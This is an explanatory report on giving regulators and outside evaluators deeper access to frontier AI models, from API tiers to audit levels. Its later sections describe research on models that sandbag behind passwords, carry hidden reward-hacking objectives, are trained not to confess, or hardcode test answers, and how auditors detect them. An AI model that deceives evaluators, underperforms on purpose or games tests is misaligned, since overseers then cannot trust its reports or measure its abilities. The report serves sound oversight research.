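# Privileged access to AI models for regulators, evaluators and other accountable users

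## What does it mean to give some users more access than others?

Privileged access to an AI model is any access beyond what the public can buy. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep them on their own computers and let customers use them remotely, so they can give some customers more access than others. An ordinary paying customer gets the released model with its safeguards and usage limits, which this report calls general access. A government laboratory that tests the same model for dangerous abilities may get a version that does not refuse harmful requests. A bank may get a stronger model months before anyone else can buy it.

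In a prominent case from April 2026, Anthropic declined to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public and offered it to a small, vetted set of companies for defensive work only, as Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* recounts. The company had found in its own testing that the model could discover hidden weaknesses in software faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human team.

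### What a developer controls

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also change it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer (the company that trained the model and controls access to it) cannot see what happens to someone else's copy or take it back.

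Developers avoid this problem by offering the model through an application programming interface, or API, a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The customer's software sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back only the output. The developer decides who may open an account and which version of the model answers. It can add standing instructions to the customer's text, screen the request and the reply with separate filters, and withhold the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. It also limits how many requests an account may send, keeps a record of them, and can close the account.

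Developers therefore keep a good deal of access to themselves. Customers do not get the weights. They usually cannot see the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes for a particular input, or the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly. They also cannot use unreleased models or read the logs of what other people do with released ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists further kinds of access that a developer could give outside testers, including a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training, and the ability to switch the filters off.

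An ordinary customer will hardly miss any of this, but the gaps can make a tester's results unreliable. Suppose a tester asks a released model for help with a dangerous pathogen and gets a refusal. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse because of its safety training, or a filter may have stopped the question before it reached the model. These can look the same from outside. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits may keep testers from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound finding. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. A tester who can see the probability that the model assigns to each successive word can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear.

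### Structured access

Discussions of controlled and graded access usually start with Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). Developers at the time saw two main options for a large model. They could publish it for anyone to download, which helped both research and misuse, or keep it to themselves, which prevented outsiders from benefiting from it or checking it. Shevlane proposed that developers instead keep possession of the system and permit "controlled, arm's length interactions" with it.

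Giving some users more access than others requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. The developer vets applicants, monitors how they use the model, and withdraws access from those who break the rules. Modification controls stop users from escaping these rules by altering the model or reconstructing it from its outputs. Neither set works well alone, since a ban on some use does little to stop someone who can retrain a private copy.

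Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as its example. OpenAI let researchers and companies query the model through an API, forbade uses such as targeted political advertising, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane connects this approach to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them. A developer that keeps the only copy of a model can at least narrow or withdraw access when harm appears.

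The structure can differ between users, which leads to privileged access. Shevlane suggested "special logins" that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users have. Researchers might also send their own analysis code to the developer's servers and get back only the results, much as some medical researchers analyze patient records without downloading them. Shevlane considered it an open research question how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose in this way before an attacker could steal the model.

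Shevlane's paper discusses the objection that structured access concentrates power. The company that profits from the model also writes the rules, grants the exceptions and judges the breaches. Shevlane noted that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggested that a neutral third party might take over such decisions, with government regulation perhaps following later. The objection is stronger when some users get more access than others, because the developer then chooses its own examiners as well as its customers.

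### Four depths of access

Researchers mostly use terms from software testing to describe how far a user can see into a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms in common use.

- Black-box access lets a user send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds limited internals, such as output probabilities or some activations.
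- White-box access opens the model's internals in full, including activations, gradients and weights.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, logs, internal test results and staff.

Researchers draw the borders between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues, who use the same terms for a scale of three access levels, count fine-tuning on a user's own data as grey-box, and grey-box has that wider sense here. Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access rather than a level above white-box, because an evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still not know what text it was trained on or which internal tests it failed.

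The depth of access also doesn't determine who is privileged. General users have black-box access, but so does a tester using a helpful-only model, because the tester still only sends text and reads the reply. The tester's access is privileged because it is to a different model. A regulator's request for "black-box access" is therefore vague unless it also specifies which version of the model it means and which filters will be running.

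### Inspecting a model and using one

Access of the same depth can also serve two different purposes, and a financial regulator may want it for both. Inspection access lets someone examine a model or how the company handles it, while capability access lets someone use a more capable or less restricted model for their own work.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to help decide who gets a loan. The regulator carries out an inspection to find out whether the model treats applicants fairly. Its staff submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's address, and read the records of past decisions. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own work or services, and it can hand over its own records and settings. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the bank doesn't have the weights or training data, so the regulator must go to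 the developer for them.

American bank regulators have not yet settled what they expect of banks that use generative AI, which includes language models, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explained that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

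The same regulator could also use a model in its own work. *Supervisory screening with large language models* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a procedure that compares bank prospectuses with capital rules and ranks the places where they may diverge, so that a supervisor can look there first. The prospectuses are for Additional Tier 1 bonds, which are meant to absorb losses when a bank is in trouble. When run on anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, the procedure picked out differences that later mattered in disputes over who should bear the losses. Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* reports that about three-quarters of supervisors use AI, up from a quarter a year earlier, though most of those use it to summarise and prepare documents. General access is probably enough for that, and privileged access becomes relevant when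 the work calls for a model that the public cannot get.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos Preview. According to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), some 50 organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, then had the model and could start looking for security flaws in their own systems. The Fed did not have it for at least three months. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate in July, "We are not the deciders as to who has access." Warsh wanted the model, and others like it, so that the Fed and other institutions could protect themselves, which is a request for capability access. The Fed also supervises banks that were already using Mythos, so it had reason to want inspection access too.

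*Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the Fed and the OCC had paused some examinations of large banks while "both regulators and banks test the new technology". This is hard to reconcile with the Fed having no access in July, unless the OCC was doing the testing or the Fed was working with other models.

A good inspection mainly helps people other than the inspector, such as borrowers, depositors and the public, and its findings are usually more useful the more widely they circulate. Capability access helps its holder first, and part of its value may depend on others not having it. For example, a bank with early access to a model can repair its software before attackers get the same model, but it loses this head start when the model goes on general sale.

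Inspection access and capability access also carry different risks. An inspector may leak trade secrets or the weak points of a model's safeguards, and an inspector who sees too little may certify a flawed model as sound. Someone given capability access to a powerful model may misuse it, lose control of the account or trust wrong answers. They may also gain an advantage over competitors whom the developer left out. A regulator that comes to depend on a company's best model for its daily work also has a reason not to quarrel with that company.

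A single grant of access can create both sets of dangers. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who receives a helpful-only model for testing and uses it to help with a cyberattack. The developer meant to give only inspection access but also gave capability access. Only the conditions on the grant, such as monitoring and a contract that limits its purpose, separate the two kinds of access.

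### Who might receive more, and what makes them accountable

Four groups have the strongest claims to privileged access. Government evaluators test models for the state, and the main ones are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Regulators such as the Fed supervise an industry and are responsible for its soundness. Independent evaluators are outside organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models or audit the companies behind them. Deployers in critical sectors, such as banks, hospitals and power companies, need to check the systems they rely on, and some also want early use of the strongest models. A developer that lets an organisation use a model before its general release is treating that organisation as a trusted partner.

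A user is accountable if somebody can find out what they did with the access and make them answer for it. Belonging to one of these groups does not make a user accountable. Four things help to do so.

The developer or another gatekeeper has to verify the user's identity, including that of each person who will hold a login. The user needs a legal duty, which may come from a statute, a licence or a contract; Charnock and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement. A log has to show who connected and what they did. Abuse has to carry a sanction, such as a closed account, a fine or the loss of a licence. These conditions depend on one another. A legal duty is little more than a promise if nobody can check whether the user meets it, and a log that names only a shared account does not show who misused it.

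It also matters who can punish an evaluator. If only the developer can, by ending the evaluator's access, the evaluator may hesitate to publish bad news. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving part of this power to a separate body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry.

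Impact is separate from accountability. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may have a large impact, because thousands of banks and hospitals run it and early access to a model that finds security flaws could protect them all. But the volunteer may work under a pseudonym, owe no legal duty to anyone and have no licence to lose. A large technology company has a verified identity and a contract, yet it may not have to tell any public body how it used the model. Outsiders often cannot compare recipients on either measure. When Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with roughly 50 organisations, for example, it named only a handful of them.

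## What exactly can an evaluator be given access to?

When a developer agrees to let an outside evaluator test a model, the two must also agree on what access the evaluator will get. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has. They designed the scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

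### Model access

At the lowest level, evaluators get no access before release. They can test only the product on sale, so the public is already exposed to any danger they find. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that independent testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were in this position in June 2026. Anthropic's filters screened each prompt and either refused flagged prompts or sent them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so even professional testers could not readily tell which model they had measured. Anthropic also kept every user's prompts and outputs for 30 days, which led some evaluators to withhold their private test questions.

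The next step is black-box access before release, which several additions can make much more informative:

- Checkpoints let the evaluator see when in training an ability appeared.
- A helpful-only model, or the option to switch off the filters, helps resolve the ambiguity of a refusal.
- The raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, can reveal sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance in a test.

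The main weakness of black-box testing is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on how skilfully they write prompts.

Grey-box access adds output probabilities, which help to measure rare behaviour, and logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities. The evaluator can also change how the model picks each word, observe some activations, and see how the filters responded to a request. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data matters most for worst-case estimates. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability, the model was already closer to having it than its ordinary answers suggested.

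With white-box access, the evaluator can view and change the model's activations, read its gradients, and test the filters separately from the model. The evaluator can use gradients to search for changes to an input that make a harmful answer more likely. The evaluator can also look for internal patterns associated with lying, or fine-tune the model with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what the model is trained to do.

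With structured access, the developer can provide all of this without handing over the weights, which evaluators almost never receive. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) attributes that observation to Andrew Trask and colleagues, who reported in August 2026 on a test of Google's Gemini using prompts that Google could not see.

### Model information

Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public information a developer might share into four types, each with three levels of disclosure. In the table, "dual-use" material is knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses, such as virology. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model.

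| Type | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; areas covered by safety training | Share of dual-use material; estimate of how much got past the filters | Detailed composition of the data; how the developer chose or generated it; controlled searches |
| Deployment set-up | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
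| Internal tests | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | Design, thresholds and error rates of filters | Direct access to filters; data used to train refusals; rules on employee access |

Information mostly helps an evaluator decide where to look and how to interpret results. If the developer estimates that a lot of virology material got past its data filters, a biosecurity tester knows what to probe first. A system prompt may show that an instruction caused the model to fail a task.

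Disclosure about internal tests also determines how much the evaluator has to take on trust. OpenAI once attested to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful, but METR could not check the claim from the attestation alone. A description of the methods would show whether the developer had tested only with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Transcripts would help more, because the evaluator could judge whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor.

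### Time

An evaluator's time with a model can range from none before release to more than 20 business days. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet EU rules, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can run public benchmarks and simple attacks, which may uncover obvious problems. They usually don't have time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat a failed run. More time lets them do this work and collect more answers, but it may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the version tested differs from the one released.

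More of one kind of access can only partly make up for less of another. Output probabilities help an evaluator who is short of time, because each sample yields more information. Full internal reports help that evaluator less, because they may not have time to read them. Some gaps remain whatever else the developer offers. For example, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) is very hard to find through black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

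### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, which they abbreviate as AL.

**AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator gets checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought and control over the filters for at least 20 business days. This level is suggested for minor updates and new models that pose little systemic risk.

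**AL2** adds grey-box tools: fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over sampling, and the filters' responses. The developer also explains its test methods and the settings of the deployed system. The minimum time is again 20 business days. This level might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.

**AL3** adds white-box access, full internal test reports, a detailed account of the training data and more than 20 business days. It might suit a model with a large jump in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. It could also suit more cases once privacy-preserving tools reliably support white-box testing.

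Developers who sign the EU Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, and three standards can define what is appropriate. "Best practice" is what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. "The state of the art" is the forefront of research and practice, and "more innovative" methods go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code.

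The match is the paper's own interpretation. For AL1, the paper notes that the Code requires access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and to its chain of thought, for monitoring after release. It infers that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, since the security risk is similar. For AL2, it cites as precedent that developers have at various times allowed fine-tuning on custom data, control over sampling, and access to output probabilities. It places white-box access beyond the state of the art because no external evaluator had piloted it on a closed model when the paper was written. It also warns that meeting the first or second standard does not guarantee compliance.

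The definitions of the levels are not entirely consistent. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 gives evaluators too little time to design their own tests, yet they set the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2. They call the information provided at AL1 "minimal", but it includes the design and error rates of the filters, which they class as substantial in their own table. AL2 omits activations, although they count these as grey-box, so an AL2 evaluator could not search a model's internals for signs of sandbagging. A developer that promises "AL2 access" should therefore list what it will provide.

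They argue that developers can clearly provide AL2 today and that it is unlikely to create significant security risks. That seems plausible for each tool on its own. But the precedents come from separate cases, some several years old, and do not show that any evaluator has received all the tools at once.

### Access for an audit of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues instead ask how confident an outsider can be in an auditor's conclusion about a company. Their table of access types lists nearly 40 sources. It includes much of the same access to models and adds board minutes, decision logs, computing records, attendance at meetings, and both interviews and casual conversations with staff. A model tester might never need these additions, but an auditor who wants to know whether a company followed its own release policy can learn little from the model alone.

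They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and logits; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated prompting or training; any intentional concealment |
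| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; some training data; interviews across departments | Negligence; favourable results that the company cherry-picked | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
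| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The two scales share some vocabulary, but their levels do not correspond. AAL-1 includes logits, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model for six weeks and still fall short of AAL-2 if it had interviewed nobody and seen no records of how the company made its decisions. A buyer who wants to know whether a model can write working attack code needs a scale like AL, while a government deciding whether to trust a developer's account of all its training runs needs one like AAL.

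Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. If large investments began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain.

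The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for third-party evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets "minimum operating conditions" for their work. It does not divide access into levels. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal test results and known vulnerabilities. Evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model if its users can.

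This ties access to the claim under test, so nobody has to demand gradients to check a simple refusal rate. But the word "sufficient" leaves the hardest question to negotiation, where the developer usually has the stronger position. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who work inside a developer to have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. This standard is firmer and easier to check, since a developer cannot easily call a tool unworkable when its own risk team uses it every day.

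### What evaluators have actually received

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company by default gives external testers models it intends to release. It provides deeper access, such as a helpful-only model, when it thinks an evaluation needs it. To estimate the worst an attacker could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself. It then asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks, because few of them had the equipment to repeat the experiment. The reviewers got parts of the work changed, but they did not produce an independent measurement.

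Evaluators have often had less than the Code's 20 days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. They also give one week for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, and they knew of no developer that had allowed more than 20 business days. AL1 therefore allows much more time than these evaluators received, even though it is supposed to represent best practice.

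Brundage and colleagues describe a similar record up to January 2026. Evaluators rarely had access for more than a few weeks and often had only days. The deepest access they knew of, given to CAISI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, was limited to API testing, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, some internal documents, company attestations and a single staff interview. Evaluators also lost time to very low usage limits and to faults that appeared only after hours of testing. Some developers updated a model partway through an evaluation, which made the earlier results invalid, or switched to a weaker version under heavy load without telling the testers.

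Figures for how long testers had access are harder to find for the models of 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, and its findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's own. Anthropic reported that METR later reached a similar result for Claude Fable 5.1. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, according to Anthropic's assessment of that model. Anthropic's summaries give the outcomes of these tests but not the number of days or the tools that the testers had, so it is unclear from them whether the one-week window of 2025 has grown.

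At least one evaluator, UK AISI, dropped to the lowest step of the scale for one model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The article cited the Financial Times, whose sources described concern within the British government.

### A worked example: GPT-5

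OpenAI's account of the external testing of GPT-5, released in 2025, has enough detail to place most of it on the three dimensions.

The evaluators' access to the model was at the upper end of black-box access. They received early checkpoints, and those working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could read the chain of thought. OpenAI does not list fine-tuning, output probabilities or activations among what it provided.

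The testers received close to the minimal level of information. OpenAI shared "select evaluation results" with them to show where the model had improved. It doesn't mention disclosing anything about the training data or the design of the filters. The testing took place before release, but OpenAI doesn't say how many days it lasted.

This was enough to establish that the model could do something. If a version without safeguards produces a workable plan for a dangerous experiment, the ability exists, however short the test. A failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator asks for such a plan 50 times and never gets one that works. If the attempts are independent, a model with a success rate of *p* would fail all 50 times with probability (1 − *p*)^50, which is below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 6 per cent. The evaluator can therefore rule out a success rate of 10 per cent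 with some confidence, but not one of 3 per cent. Even this conclusion applies only to the prompts and the version tested.

The evaluators could not show what GPT-5 would do after fine-tuning, so they had no firm upper bound on its abilities. Those who read the chain of thought could catch sandbagging in the written reasoning, but they could not search the activations for other sandbagging. OpenAI chose which internal results to share, so outsiders could not rule out less favourable ones. Tests on an early checkpoint also do not establish that the released model behaved the same way. An evaluator would need a way to match the two versions, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-2 and above.

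## Does deeper access let evaluators find more?

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models relied almost entirely on black-box testing. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits could not be rigorous, and much of the later research builds on their argument or tests part of it. Some in the industry held the opposite view. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

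The argument for deeper access had five main premises:

- Black-box tests can show that a failure exists, but they cannot show that none does.
- Outputs can mislead. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.
- Gradients make attacks stronger. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used gradients to attack an open model and then tried the same text on the closed one.
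- Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that a developer has trained a model to suppress.
- A model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, as an example of a problem whose absence is hard to establish with black-box testing. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers when a user claims to be conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, black-box testing can only provide examples of unchanged answers. Showing that the model's activations contain no information about the user's politics would be much stronger evidence, because the model would then have no basis for changing its answers.

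Researchers have since measured how much sampling misses, whether fine-tuning recovers suppressed abilities, whether a model's internals can be used to detect falsified answers, and whether tools for reading internals help auditors find hidden behaviour. The evidence is stronger for fine-tuning than for reading internals. None of these experiments tested whether an auditor can prove that a large model has no suppressed abilities or hidden behaviour.

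There is also a case for black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call it the minimum for an informative audit and list three advantages: the same test works on any kind of model, the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and the developer exposes less. They leave open which audits need more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) take up that question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measuring what access adds in three different audits.

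### What sampling misses

If a model behaves badly once in 10,000 answers, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. The chance of seeing it in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is 0.0001, so *n* must be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or 29,956. For rare behaviours this is roughly 3/*p*, so a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about three million queries.

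An evaluator who sees a behaviour once also learns little about how often it happens. To estimate the rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value, the evaluator needs about 100 occurrences, which takes about a million queries if the behaviour occurs once in 10,000. Such low rates still matter because a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce a one-in-a-million failure about 1,000 times a day.

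Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking a single answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass their safety training. In their most likely answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied harmfully with 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent.

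Output probabilities offer a shortcut when the evaluator has an exact response in mind. Its probability is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive tokens, which are words or parts of words:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If a harmful response has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.4, the response has a probability of 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. The evaluator supplies the response, and the model can compute its probability in a single pass.

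However, the shortcut measures the probability of one exact wording, and evaluators usually care about a behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. Calculating the probability of a particular sentence took little compute, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. They also measured the probability of a revealing keyword, which gave higher figures but assumed that the attacker could write the start of the model's answer. Sampling many answers and counting the useful ones came closer to the real risk, but it required the extra compute they were trying to avoid.

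The figure also applies to only one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. The chance is harder to estimate for models that reason before they answer, because it depends on the reasoning, and the evaluator would have to average over many possible chains of reasoning. Output probabilities can also leak details of a model's design, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

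Jones and colleagues used these probabilities for 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest probability of a bad answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries of the same kind. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they ran the method on two of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

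With access to a model's internals, an evaluator can estimate how likely it is to give a certain kind of answer, however that answer is worded. Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the alteration. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original is on average 2,000 times less likely to produce those answers, the original's rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. The method could estimate rates of that size with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimates.

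Other researchers have used internals differently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sampled only from the original model, but repeatedly shifted effort to partial answers whose internal signals suggested they were heading for the rare event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where direct sampling is impractical. They tested only tiny models of one to four layers, and which method worked best depended on whether the evaluator would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger.

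In all this work, the evaluator already knows which behaviour to measure. Deeper access mainly makes the measurement more efficient, and for moderately rare behaviour an evaluator with a generous query limit could get the same answer through queries alone.

### Searching for a hidden problem

Finding an unknown problem is harder. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which they train a problem into a model and see whether others can find it without being told what it is.

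In a prominent 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team limited to an API failed.

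The game is good evidence that API access can be insufficient. It is weaker evidence for white-box access in particular, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the result does not show which they needed. The game also involved only four teams and one model, and the organisers could not repeat it with the same participants, who by then knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the last problem by using an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with its target and received one additional tool at a time. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the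 behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, and the target continued each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools were also black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strictly not to confess.

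Some white-box tools gave the agent misleading evidence, and others gave it useful evidence that it failed to use. One tool shifted the target models' activations towards honesty, but the altered models then admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In another case, the target model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

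These results do not show that general access is enough. The best tool requires an interface that lets the evaluator drop the chat format, and another of the top three requires permission to write the start of the model's answer. A developer could allow both without exposing any of the model's internals.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects what auditors find. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing the behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the results of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, also depend strongly on how the behaviour was planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found the same dependence in models with planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning. They recommend checking that the training has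 left the model's other abilities and its internal activity close to normal.

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a readable trace in its activations. A problem that arose by accident over a long training run may be more diffuse, so games that use planted behaviours could overstate what white-box tools would find in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

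### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning has a better record than reading internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a game that UK AISI ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which by reading transcripts, trying prompts, and applying probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's activations.

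The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. Reading the models' answers did not help much, because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the first team had planted, such as a tendency to use double negatives.

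The investigators then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the training sometimes improved honest models too.

That failure may not matter much to someone testing for dangerous capabilities, who needs to know the model's full capabilities. Fine-tuning revealed these even when it did not reveal whether the model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms because of goals of its own.

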